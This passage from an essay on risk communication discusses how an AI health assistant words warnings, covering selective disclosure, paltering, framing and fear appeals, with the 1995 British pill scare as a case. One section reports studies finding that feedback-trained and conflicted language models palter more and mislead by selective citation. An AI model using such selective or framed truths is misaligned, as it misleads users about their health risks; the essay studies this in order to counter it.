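- **The user can tell that something is missing.** Someone who doesn't know whether there are five relevant facts or fifty cannot draw conclusions from the ones left out. Milgrom mentions this case but does not analyse it.
- **The user knows which way the assistant leans.** Some developers gain when users stop taking a drug and others when they enrol in a programme. A sceptic who guesses wrong will correct in the wrong direction.
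- **The user can take everything in.** If the buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, Milgrom shows that the salesman may simply report the most favourable ones.

The last condition is a serious problem for short warnings. Suppose each of ten facts has a two in three chance of being alarming if the danger is real and a one in three chance otherwise. The assistant has room for three facts and picks alarming ones. A trusting reader who starts at 50 per cent doubles the odds of danger for each fact and reaches 89 per cent. A sceptical reader who knows the policy learns only that at least three of the ten facts were alarming, which justifies a rise from 50 to about 59 per cent. The sceptical reader is not misled but still doesn't get the information in the other seven facts.

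People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple disclosure game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Users of a health assistant get very little feedback, because with a yearly risk of 4 in 1,000, almost all of them will be fine whether or not they follow the painkiller warning.

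The two results are consistent because Milgrom's salesman already has the data, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses what to find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor does just as well if allowed to conceal results, as long as the judge knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the prosecutor reports. A sceptical listener can therefore get the speaker to disclose everything they know, but can't learn what tests the speaker never ran would have shown. For example, an assistant that searches only for case reports of bleeding and passes on every one has disclosed everything it found, but it never looked for other evidence.

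### How speakers and targets judge a misleading truth

*Paltering* means misleading someone with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, in which the deceiver passively lets a mistake stand. In the paper's example, a negotiating partner asks a manager about next year's sales. The manager expects them to be flat but replies that sales have grown consistently for ten years. "This painkiller doubles your risk" misleads in the same way when the speaker knows that the user overestimates the starting risk.

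Speakers find it easier to excuse paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, than lying. In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either tell the truth or lie. Others could either tell the truth or palter by saying how well the car had started in the cold the week before. The palter was used by 71 per cent of those who could choose it, and the lie by 55 per cent, even though the lie had an 80 per cent chance of earning a sale and a $1 bonus and the palter only 60 per cent. Participants also rated the palter as more ethical than the lie, at 4.05 against 2.12 on a seven-point scale.

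In a survey of 184 executives, 52 per cent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21 per cent said they lied outright that often. About a third considered their palters honest. The survey deserves some caution because Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, has faced allegations of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. Three of her four co-authors say on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page where the authors report who collected the data, that she helped collect data for the survey but not for any of the paper's other studies. The fourth does not know.

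The targets of a palter see little difference between it and a lie. Rogers and colleagues had 80 students play landowners negotiating face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial use, which the buyer planned. Some buyers admitted this, some claimed they planned to build homes, and some paltered by saying they had only ever developed residential property.

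| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept | Sellers' rating of the buyer's honesty after learning the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

The differences between the palter and the lie were not statistically significant on any of the three measures. In two further experiments that compared the two sides directly, palterers judged their own behaviour significantly more moral than their counterparts did. In the last experiment, participants considered palters in reply to a direct question less ethical than unprompted ones. If a user asks an AI system whether two medicines are safe together, a true but misleading answer is a prompted palter.

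Negotiators expect some gamesmanship from each other, so these numbers may not carry over to health advice, where patients might well be less forgiving. The gap between the two sides suggests that people who judge warnings should ask readers what they came to believe, because checking only whether each sentence is true means accepting the palterer's own defence.

### What language models do with facts

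Recent experiments suggest that language models persuade people mainly by stating many facts. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Hackenburg and colleagues found in large experiments that filling messages with facts increased persuasion more than personalising them or using a larger model. Their results, published in Science in 2025, also showed that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. Lin and colleagues reported in Nature the same year that AI agents effectively persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

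We would expect that pattern from trusting readers, who multiply the odds again with each new fact. It is also compatible with good persuasion, because a person with strong evidence will cite a lot of it too. However, the experiments were about politics, and a patient with no settled opinion about a drug might be easier to persuade than a voter. Developers should at least not treat a high density of facts as a sign that a warning is fair.

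Few of these experiments isolate the effect of selection. In one condition of Google DeepMind's study with 10,101 participants, the model had a hidden goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, which is close to the painkiller planner's situation. But the control group read cards that the researchers had picked to favour one option, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to a biased selection. To measure the effect of selection itself, the study would need a third group that read a balanced set of cards.

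Training can make models palter more. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards answers people rate highly. Here the reward was the immediate satisfaction of shoppers asking about products. After training, more than 80 per cent of answers got the top rating, and paltering rose by 57.8 per cent, more than empty rhetoric, vague wording or unsupported claims. On two other sets of questions, paltering rose by 7.9 and 4.1 per cent.

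Paltering also became more harmful. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each habit reduced the value of what shoppers chose, with the other habits held constant. The loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. Shoppers gave high ratings before they could find out how the product turned out, so those ratings did not protect them. A health assistant that learns from thumbs-up ratings has the same weakness, although it would more likely learn to select comforting facts than frightening ones.

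In a separate test with larger models, Liang and colleagues added a conflict of interest by asking the assistant to serve both the user and an institution. All four habits became more common, and paltering by GPT-4o-mini rose by 9.7 per cent. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step also raised its paltering, by 11.5 per cent. These models are now old. Another model labelled the responses and matched the majority of human raters in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, but the humans agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Paltering is hard to label because the label depends on what the response leaves out.

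The same paper's "Bullshit Index" illustrates how truth checks miss selection. The index is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between how probable a model considers a statement and whether the model asserts it. A score near 0 means that the model's claims follow its beliefs. A model that answered honestly about every fact it was asked about would score close to 0, even if it volunteered only the alarming facts when it gave a warning.

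The models in Giannouris and colleagues' experiment rarely omitted unfavourable facts, but they were summarising a list that the researchers had supplied. An assistant answering a patient's question has no such list, so it can omit a fact by never looking for it, and it can also choose among sources. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies selective citation of real sources and accurate quotation out of context as forms of deception by language models. A user who followed every link in a warning that used these methods would find that the sources were real and the quotations accurate.

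### A procedure for choosing the facts

The steps below apply these results to a single warning. Nobody appears to have tested the steps together, and the judgements of strength in the third step will usually be rough.

1. **Write down the decision.** A fact is material if it could change what a sensible user would do. For the painkiller, this includes the rise in bleeding risk, how much pain the user would be in without the drug, and which painkiller it is, since some carry more risk than others.
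2. **Search in both directions before settling on advice.** The assistant should look for evidence of safety as hard as for evidence of danger, and keep a record of its searches, including those that found nothing. Otherwise it can disclose everything it knows and still mislead.
3. **Judge the direction and strength of each fact, and merge facts that overlap.** Three articles about one group of patients should count once.
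4. **Shorten the list without changing where it points.** A reader of the short version should end up with about the same belief as a reader of the full list. Equal numbers from each side will not always achieve this. If eight facts favour danger by 2 to 1 and two favour safety, the full list takes an undecided reader to 98 per cent, while two from each side would leave that reader at 50. A tally such as "eight of the ten findings point to danger" takes one sentence, and the strongest facts on each side can follow it.
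5. **State how often such warnings prove unnecessary.** In the alarm example, the false-alarm rate is 3 in 7, the share of safe cases in which the alarm sounds. The user needs a different figure, the share of alarms that are false, which is one half. A developer can estimate both by following up a sample of warnings, and should publish them, because a user who doesn't know them cannot tell a careful alarm from a trigger-happy one.
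6. **Say what was left out.** "I looked only at serious bleeding, not at effects on the stomach or kidneys" tells the user that there is more to ask about. If the omitted facts lean one way, the assistant should say which way.

The plain version of the painkiller warning passes most of these steps. It gives both risks but omits what the user would lose by stopping and whether another painkiller would be safer. Both facts matter to the user with severe arthritis, and two more sentences would add them.

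In an emergency, the assistant's message should be shorter. If someone's breathing is failing, the assistant should give only the most important fact and tell them to call an ambulance. A balanced list of facts wouldn't change the decision to call, and the assistant can give the rest once help is on the way.

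## Choosing the numbers and the wording

After an assistant decides which facts to give, it still has to choose the numbers and words to express them. It can make the painkiller's added bleeding risk sound larger or smaller in at least six ways without saying anything false.

| Choice | Sounds larger | Sounds smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or gain | "4 in 1,000 have a serious bleed, against 2 without it" | "99.6 per cent come to no harm, against 99.8 without it" |
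| Relative or absolute | "Twice the risk" | "2 more cases per 1,000 people a year" |
| Count or percentage | "2,000 more bleeds a year among a million users" | "A rise of 0.2 percentage points" |
| Time span | "Nearly 20 more bleeds per 1,000 people over ten years" | "One more bleed per 180,000 people a day" |
| Comparison | "Riskier than taking no painkiller" | "Safer than some other painkillers" |
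| Words for likelihood | "Serious bleeding is a known side effect" | "Serious bleeding is uncommon" |

A planner that gains when users stop taking the painkiller would choose from the left column, and one that gains from painkiller sales would choose from the right. Some of these choices influence people much more than others.

### Gains and losses

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave each of two versions of the disease problem to about 150 students. The students chose between a certain outcome and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 people and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Most accepted the certain outcome when it was described as 200 people saved, but rejected it when it was described as 400 deaths.

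Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. In a 1992 version of the theory, a typical person values a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88. If we leave out the theory's separate adjustment for probabilities, the two problems come out like this:

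Lives saved: 200^0.88 ≈ 106 for the certain option, 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 for the gamble

Lives lost: −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439 for the certain option, 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418 for the gamble

The certain option wins when the wording counts survivors, and the gamble wins when it counts deaths.

The effect has replicated well, though it is smaller than it first seemed. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the problem with 6,271 people in 36 samples. They found a difference between the two groups of 0.60 standard deviations (d = 0.60), compared with 1.13 in the original study. An effect of 0.60 is roughly the difference between 64 and 36 per cent of people choosing an option. The effect was about the same size in the United States as elsewhere, and online as in the laboratory.

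The medical version is closer to a real warning. McNeil and colleagues, in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reprints the figures. Some participants read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation, all 100 live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Other participants read the same figures as deaths, with 10 people dying around the time of surgery and none during radiation. Among those who read about survival, 18 per cent chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read about deaths. Physicians were as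 susceptible as patients, so medical training does not seem to protect people from the effect.

These experiments ask people to choose between two options with different risks. A warning more often describes what follows from taking or ignoring one piece of advice, such as "if you stop, you avoid a bleed" or "if you carry on, you risk one". Researchers call this goal framing, and it has very little effect. Meta-analyses by O'Keefe and Jensen put its effect on persuasion at about d = 0.10. A 2021 meta-analysis of messages about food found that positive wording improved people's attitudes by 0.82 but their intentions by only 0.05. A developer's choice between "stopping protects you" and "carrying on endangers you" therefore probably matters less than other choices about the warning.

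Where framing has a strong effect, stating both outcomes is a simple remedy. The political scientist James Druckman rewrote the certain option as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the effect disappeared. It is unclear whether this worked because readers saw both frames or because the original sentence left out half the outcome. David Mandel has argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", but Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, reran the problem with precise wording and the effect survived. The order in which people think about the considerations also matters. In *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025), changing that order cut the framing effect from d = 0.92 to 0.39. For the painkiller, stating both outcomes means writing "4 have a serious bleed and 996 do not".

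A subtler frame makes partial protection look complete. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study of a vaccine that cuts the chance of a disease from 20 to 10 per cent. People found it more attractive when told that it gave full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains than when told that it worked in half of all cases. An assistant could use the same trick by telling the user that stopping the painkiller "completely removes the bleeding risk it adds". This is true, but the user would still have a bleeding risk of 2 in 1,000 from the blood thinner.

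### Relative and absolute risk

Relative risk also depends on which outcome the writer counts. If the assistant counts bleeds, the painkiller doubles the number from 2 to 4 in 1,000. If it counts people who come to no harm, the number falls by 0.2 per cent, from 998 to 996. The absolute difference is 2 people in 1,000 either way, which is a good reason to prefer it.

*Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl and colleagues, 2011) is a Cochrane review of 35 studies of such formats. People understood relative and absolute risk reductions about equally well, but they perceived the relative ones as larger (by 0.41 standard deviations) and found them more persuasive (by 0.66). A critic of the doubling version would predict roughly this result. Most of this evidence concerns the benefits of treatments, so the effect sizes may differ for warnings about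 harm.

Relative risk is still useful because the ratio often stays roughly the same across patients whose starting risks differ, while the absolute increase does not. If the painkiller also doubles the risk for a user who has bled before and whose starting risk is 20 in 1,000, it adds 20 bleeds per 1,000 people a year. An assistant that knew this history but quoted the average increase of 2 would reassure the user with a figure that is true on average but too low for them. It should use the ratio to calculate the user's risk with the painkiller, then give the absolute risks without and with it, which are 20 and 40 in 1,000 a year.

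### Counts, time spans and comparisons

Many people understand counts such as "4 in 1,000" more easily than percentages below 1%. In the Cochrane review, readers understood counts better than percentages by 0.69 standard deviations, mostly in problems about medical tests. But counts can mislead too, because people attend to the first number and neglect the second. In Yamagishi's *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 of 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 of 100. A warning should therefore use the same denominator throughout. "1 in 500" and "1 in 250" are correct for the painkiller, but the reader has to notice that the smaller denominator means a higher risk.

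The time span should match the decision. Someone taking the painkiller for a week after a sprain faces an added risk of about 1 in 26,000, which the yearly figure exaggerates. Someone with arthritis may take it for ten years, which raises the risk of at least one serious bleed over that time from about 20 to 39 in 1,000 if the yearly risk stays constant. But risks often change over time. EMEA's *Combined oral contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2001), a report by the European medicines regulator, states that the added risk of a blood clot is highest in the first year a woman takes any combined pill, so an average over many years would understate the risk to a new user.

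The same report shows that a risk can look large or small depending on the comparison. It puts the yearly rate of clots at 30 to 40 per 100,000 women on the newer "third-generation" pills, about 20 on older pills and 5 to 10 among women who take neither. It also estimates 60 clots per 100,000 pregnancies. A third-generation pill therefore carries up to twice the clot risk of an older pill and three to eight times the risk of no pill, but a lower risk than a pregnancy. The right comparison is with what the reader would otherwise do. For a woman choosing between brands, that is taking the older pill. For a woman who might stop taking the pill altogether, the risk from pregnancy also matters, but it should be weighted by her chance of becoming pregnant. For the painkiller user, the alternative is usually another way of treating the pain, and the assistant may have to ask what the user has tried.

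### Words and figures for uncertainty

Words such as "rare" seem friendlier than numbers but mean different things to different readers. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) tested this with 120 patients on cholesterol drugs. Patients told that constipation was "common" guessed on average that 34 per cent of people would get it, while those told the actual figure of 2.5 per cent guessed 8 per cent. Patients told that pancreatitis was "rare" guessed 18 per cent on average, although the true figure was 0.04 per cent.

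Words like "uncommon" can also hide the fact a warning is meant to convey. European drug leaflets use "uncommon" for side effects that affect between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 people. Serious bleeding is "uncommon" both with and without the painkiller, so a user who read only that word would not learn that the painkiller affects the risk.

The figures themselves can also be uncertain. Writers often leave this uncertainty out because they fear losing the reader's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, and a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. An assistant can therefore write "about 2 more bleeds, possibly as few as 1 or as many as 4" with little loss of trust, if the studies support that range.

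### The 1995 pill scare

On 19 October 1995 the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the British government on drug safety, announced that combined pills containing desogestrel or gestodene carried about twice as high a risk of blood clots in the veins as older pills. It wrote to every doctor. The Guttmacher Institute describes the letter as an attempt to convey a very small absolute increase in risk, but The Independent's *The risks of telling all* summarised the finding as "double the risk". According to *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'* (Mansour and Szarewski, 1999), the committee issued the warning before the studies behind it were published, and many doctors received their letters only after the media had reported it.

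The regulator later estimated that the newer pills caused 10 to 20 extra clots a year per 100,000 women. Between 1 and 2 per cent of such clots are fatal, which means 1 to 4 extra deaths a year per million women. "Double" is the top of the regulator's estimated range of 1.5 to 2.0 times the risk.

Many women stopped taking the pill. The Independent reported an official study suggesting that one in twenty users may have stopped because of the warnings, and the abortion rate in women aged 15 to 44 rose from 14.5 per 1,000 in October 1995 to 16 in June 1996. Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, tried to separate the warning's effect from ordinary trends. They measured the change between the five months before October 1995 and the five months after, and compared it with the change over the same months a year earlier.

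| Outcome | Estimated rise | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptions | 7.4% | 4.2 to 10.7% |
| Abortions | 9.5% | 4.2 to 15.1% |
| Births | 6.9% | 3.9 to 10.0% |

The researchers found no similar jump in 1996 or 1997, when there was no warning. Conceptions rose by 8 to 11 per cent among women under 30, but by only 2.8 per cent among those aged 36 and over, an estimate compatible with no effect. Births rose most among women outside the labour force and in the most deprived areas.

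Estimates of the total are less certain. A later article, The Independent's *Health*, put it at almost 30,000 extra unintended pregnancies, with 14,000 extra abortions and 12,500 extra births. Abortions make up more than half of the extra pregnancies whose outcomes it gives, while Del Bono and colleagues put the share at about a quarter. The article also mentioned a figure of 30,000 abortions, which it called debatable. In both accounts, the harm was large compared with the 1 to 4 deaths per million women that the newer pills were causing.

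The harm came from how women responded to the warning. Switching to an older pill cut a woman's yearly risk of a clot by 10 to 20 in 100,000. But a woman who stopped taking the pill and became pregnant had a clot risk of about 60 in 100,000, which was higher than her risk on the pill she gave up, and she may not have wanted the pregnancy.

On balance, the evidence supports the committee's warning. Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved it, but the regulator's 2001 review upheld the increase in risk, and Hollander reports in *Most Refined Analysis to Date Confirms Link Between Third-Generation Pills and Venous Thromboembolism* that data from a large British database also confirmed it.

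It is harder to say how much of the harm the word "double" caused, because no comparison group received a version with absolute risks, and the leak, the headlines and the unprepared doctors also contributed. The official advice also included the right comparison. The Independent's *Anatomy of a Pill scare*, which defends the warning, says that the risks of all oral contraceptives are small and "the risks of pregnancy far higher". But people could repeat "double" without the sentences that qualified it. The same could happen with AI warnings, since users skim answers and forward screenshots. The sentence that contains the alarming number should also contain the starting risk.

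### What a speaker's choice of frame reveals

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that reacting to a frame is often rational, because speakers do not choose frames at random. Speakers tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that the glass was fuller before. They also tend to mention a property when there is more of it than they expected, so a patient whose surgeon chooses to talk about deaths can reasonably infer that the surgeon is worried.

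The listener's update from the planner model shows how wording can change a user's estimate of whether a risk is serious. Suppose assistants write "doubles your risk" in 60 per cent of cases where the added risk deserves serious thought, and in 20 per cent of cases where it is trivial. The phrase is then three times as likely when the risk is serious, so a user who starts at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, from the wording alone.

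This is a good defence of the listener, though it probably does not explain every framing effect. In 2002 Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then offered them a choice between four for certain and a gamble on two or six. The birds that expected seven, for which four was a loss, were more inclined to gamble. Nobody had described the options to the starlings, so they had no wording to interpret.

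The argument is a poor defence of a speaker who picks frames for effect. If an assistant writes "doubles your risk" to every user because the phrase gets people to stop, it uses the phrase equally often for serious and trivial risks. The phrase then gives no information about whether the risk is serious, and a user who knew the policy would stay at 50 per cent. Most users don't know the policy and go to 75 per cent, because they assume the assistant chooses words as an honest speaker would. The assistant benefits from that assumption. This use of the frame comes close to paltering, since it implies a judgement the assistant has not made.

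A recommendation is much easier to question when it is stated openly than when it is expressed only through the choice between "4 bleed" and "996 don't". A pharmacist who says "this doubles your risk" may honestly believe that the patient should stop, and a patient who picks up on this has learned something. But if the pharmacist says "I think you should stop, and here is why", the patient can also ask what the recommendation assumes about the value of pain relief. The case for stating recommendations openly is stronger still for an AI system, because users have little idea what it treats as normal or what its developer rewards.

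### What the evidence-communication literature recommends

Researchers on risk communication largely agree on how to present numbers. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) uses the pill scare as a leading example and recommends absolute risks and counts instead of relative risks and bare percentages. *Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) advises communicators more broadly to inform rather than persuade, to offer balance but not false balance, to disclose uncertainties, to state the quality of the evidence, and to warn readers in advance about likely misinformation.

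With an invented range for the uncertainty, a painkiller warning along these lines might read:

"Of 1,000 people on your blood thinner, about 2 have a serious bleed in a year and 998 do not. Of 1,000 who also take this painkiller every day, about 4 have one and 996 do not. The studies are fairly consistent, but the true increase could be from 1 to 4 extra bleeds. Your risk is higher if you have bled before."

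The main drawback of this version is its length. It has more than sixty words, while "This painkiller doubles your risk of serious bleeding" has eight, and some users will stop reading before the end. If the danger is urgent, such as when someone's breathing is failing, that can be reason enough to use a shorter warning.

Most warnings are less urgent than they feel to the people who issue them, and simple arithmetic can often show how much less. For every million women on the newer pills, the extra risk came to between 2 and 4 clots a week, and at most one death every three months. Delaying the public warning by a week so that the letters reached doctors first would have meant a few more clots per million users. The committee might still have reasonably feared a leak, since broadcasters had the story before many doctors did. But that was a reason to prepare a balanced version early, and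 the risk of clots was low enough to leave time to write one.

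## Deciding how much fear to arouse

A *fear appeal*, such as the story version of the painkiller warning, is a message that tries to change behaviour by arousing fear of a harm. Psychologists have been studying whether such messages work since at least 1953. That year, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students talks on dental hygiene and found that the most frightening talk changed their habits least. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach identified three defensive reactions: people stopped listening, turned against the speaker, or avoided the topic and played down the threat. Researchers still disagree about how common these reactions are, and they have done much less research on how much fear a given danger warrants.

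### How fear leads to action or to denial

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the best-known explanation in 1992, the *extended parallel process model*. *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, a study of health warnings on sweets, uses it to predict when shoppers will respond to a warning and when they will ignore it. The model has four steps:

1. **The person judges the threat.** This involves its severity (how bad the harm would be) and their own susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to them). If the threat seems small, they ignore the message.
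2. **If the threat seems serious, the person feels fear and judges the response.** They ask whether the recommended action works, which is called response efficacy, and whether they could carry it out, which is called self-efficacy.
3. **If the action seems workable, they try to control the danger.** They might look for more information, book a vaccination or stop taking a drug.
4. **If it does not, they try to control the fear.** They might avoid the subject, decide that the risk is exaggerated or dismiss whoever warned them.

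Suppose two users read the story about the bleeding patient. One has a sprained ankle and can rest it for a week, so the model predicts that fear will lead this user to give up the painkiller. The other has severe arthritis and has already tried everything else. With no obvious way to act on the warning, this user may decide that the assistant is alarmist and stop asking it about medicines, and a more frightening story would make that more likely.

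### What the experiments found on average

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, found that they usually work, but not very strongly. It combined 248 samples with 27,372 people, comparing groups that received a frightening message with groups that received a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), roughly the difference between 57 and 43 per cent of people taking the advice. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, it rose by one standard deviation, so a large increase in fear produced a fairly small change in the other outcomes.

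Some kinds of message did better than others:

| Feature of the message | Effect with the feature | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| States that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Recommends acting once, not repeatedly | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Stresses both severity and personal susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.12 |

Effects were also slightly larger in samples with more women. These comparisons are mostly between different studies, so other differences between the messages might explain the results.

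Messages that stressed severity alone had an effect of 0.23, and their effect on actual behaviour was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The painkiller story has this weakness because it describes how bad a bleed can be but not how likely one is for this user. A planner trying to get more users to stop could add "this could happen to you", but that is true of almost any risk. An honest warning would give the likelihood as 2 extra bleeds per 1,000 people a year, which many users would find reassuring.

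Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested whether very frightening messages persuade better than moderately frightening ones. Only 21 samples came from studies with at least three levels of fear, and in these the difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. The estimate is imprecise, but it gives designers no reason to go beyond a moderate level. *How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* addresses the concern that ethics committees would never allow a truly terrifying message in an experiment. It compares experimental messages with real events such as wars and hurricanes, and finds that the two aroused similar levels of fear. It concludes that persuasion probably keeps rising with threat, as earlier meta-analyses had found. The comparison by Tannenbaum and colleagues seems better evidence about very frightening messages, because it compares levels of fear within the same studies.

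### The objection that fear needs a workable response

Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that frightening people changes their behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances". People who doubt they can cope with a threat react defensively, and these are often the people campaigners most want to reach. Much of the support comes from *Threatening communication*, a stricter meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, not just intentions. In the six studies that qualified, threat improved behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high, but had no reliable effect when it was low. In a separate article, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) call threatening communication "at best an ineffective method".

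Tannenbaum and colleagues disagree. They found a positive average effect even without efficacy statements, and no condition in which fear appeals reliably backfired. But readers may already have a workable response that the message doesn't mention. Most smokers, for example, know that quitting would help, so a warning doesn't need to state it. One study in their data suggests that fear appeals can fail when the response looks weak. Among 555 smokers, threat had no effect on intentions to quit when the message offered little efficacy (−0.01), and a large effect when it offered a lot (0.81).

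Averages can also hide people who react badly. *Desire Versus Efficacy in Smokers’ Paradoxical Reactions to Pictorial Health Warnings* reports that pictorial warnings raised intentions to quit among smokers who were confident they could quit and lowered them among those who were not. These effects can cancel out in the average, making a warning that discourages some smokers appear merely ineffective. Anger is another sign that a message may not be working. In the meta-analyses reported in *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), people angered by a message were less persuaded by it, with a correlation of −0.23.

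*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a newer synthesis, makes the advice about efficacy more specific. It analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and left out studies that measured only attitudes. The average effect was 0.31, with 0.35 for messages that stated that the recommended action works and 0.18 for those that did not address the point. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no difference (0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without), which surprised the researchers because Witte's model calls for both kinds of statement. However, only one study had varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy, and about half the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. A pensioner managing several medicines might need more encouragement.

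This result is convenient for anyone who wants to inform as well as persuade. A response efficacy statement such as "If you stop the painkiller, your yearly risk goes back to about 2 in 1,000" also gives the user evidence of what the recommended action achieves. Encouragement such as "You can do this!" adds no evidence, and in these data it didn't add persuasion either.

Both sides have less evidence about behaviour than the size of the literature suggests. The systematic review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* found 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to uptake.

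### Pictures on cigarette packs

The best evidence on behaviour comes from warnings on cigarette packs. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial with 2,149 adult smokers in North Carolina and California. They brought in their own cigarettes every week for four weeks, and staff stuck labels on the packs. Half got one of the existing American text warnings on the side of the pack. The rest got a warning with a picture of the harm from smoking, covering the top half of the front and back.

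| Outcome | Text warning | Pictorial warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to quit for at least a day | 34% | 40% |
| Not smoking for the last seven days of the trial | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| Fear caused by the warning (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Thinking about the warning (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Conversations about the warning in the past week | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Perceived likelihood of harm from smoking (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.4 |

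The pictures led about one extra smoker in 17 to try to quit, without changing how likely smokers thought they were to be harmed. Their average rating of that likelihood was well below the top of the scale, so it could have risen. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Pictures on cigarette warning labels can help smokers kick the habit* describes a later meta-analysis that similarly concluded that pictures make quitting more likely but do not necessarily change beliefs about risk.

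In a follow-up, *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts*, Brewer, Parada and colleagues (2019) examined what might explain the effect. Beliefs and attitudes about smoking hardly changed. The extra quit attempts were associated with more attention to the warning, stronger negative emotion, more thought about the harms and more conversations. The trial assigned labels at random, but not emotions or conversations, so the order of events is uncertain. For example, smokers may talk about the warning more because they have already decided to quit.

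If a good warning must correct people's estimates of a risk, these pictures failed. But on Noggle's account of manipulation, they may still have been legitimate if they brought smokers' fear into line with a danger the smokers already knew about. Another trial supports this reading. In *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers*, Evans, Peters and colleagues (2015) found that smokers remembered more of the warning's information when it came with a picture. However, a large unpleasant image on both sides of a pack may simply keep bothering smokers. Brewer and colleagues cannot rule this out, because their pictorial labels were also bigger and more prominent than the text labels.

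The effect may not extend to all smokers, because those who joined the trial may have been more interested in quitting than most. The trial also relied on smokers' own reports of their quit attempts. Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, spent three months following daily smokers who were not ready to quit. Graphic labels made them think more about quitting, but did not change how many quit or how much they smoked. Witte's model would explain this if these smokers doubted that they could quit. The pictorial labels in the earlier trial did not address such doubts either, because the researchers had removed the quitline number, which tobacco companies were contesting in court.

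### Emotional messages in the British pandemic

On 22 March 2020, the day before Britain's first lockdown, the government's behavioural science advisers listed ways to get more people to keep their distance. They wrote that many people did not feel personally threatened by the coronavirus, perhaps because few people in their demographic group were dying. They advised raising "the perceived level of personal threat" among the complacent, using "hard-hitting emotional messaging". In the next sentence, they added that such messages must also make clear what people could do to reduce the threat if they were to be effective.

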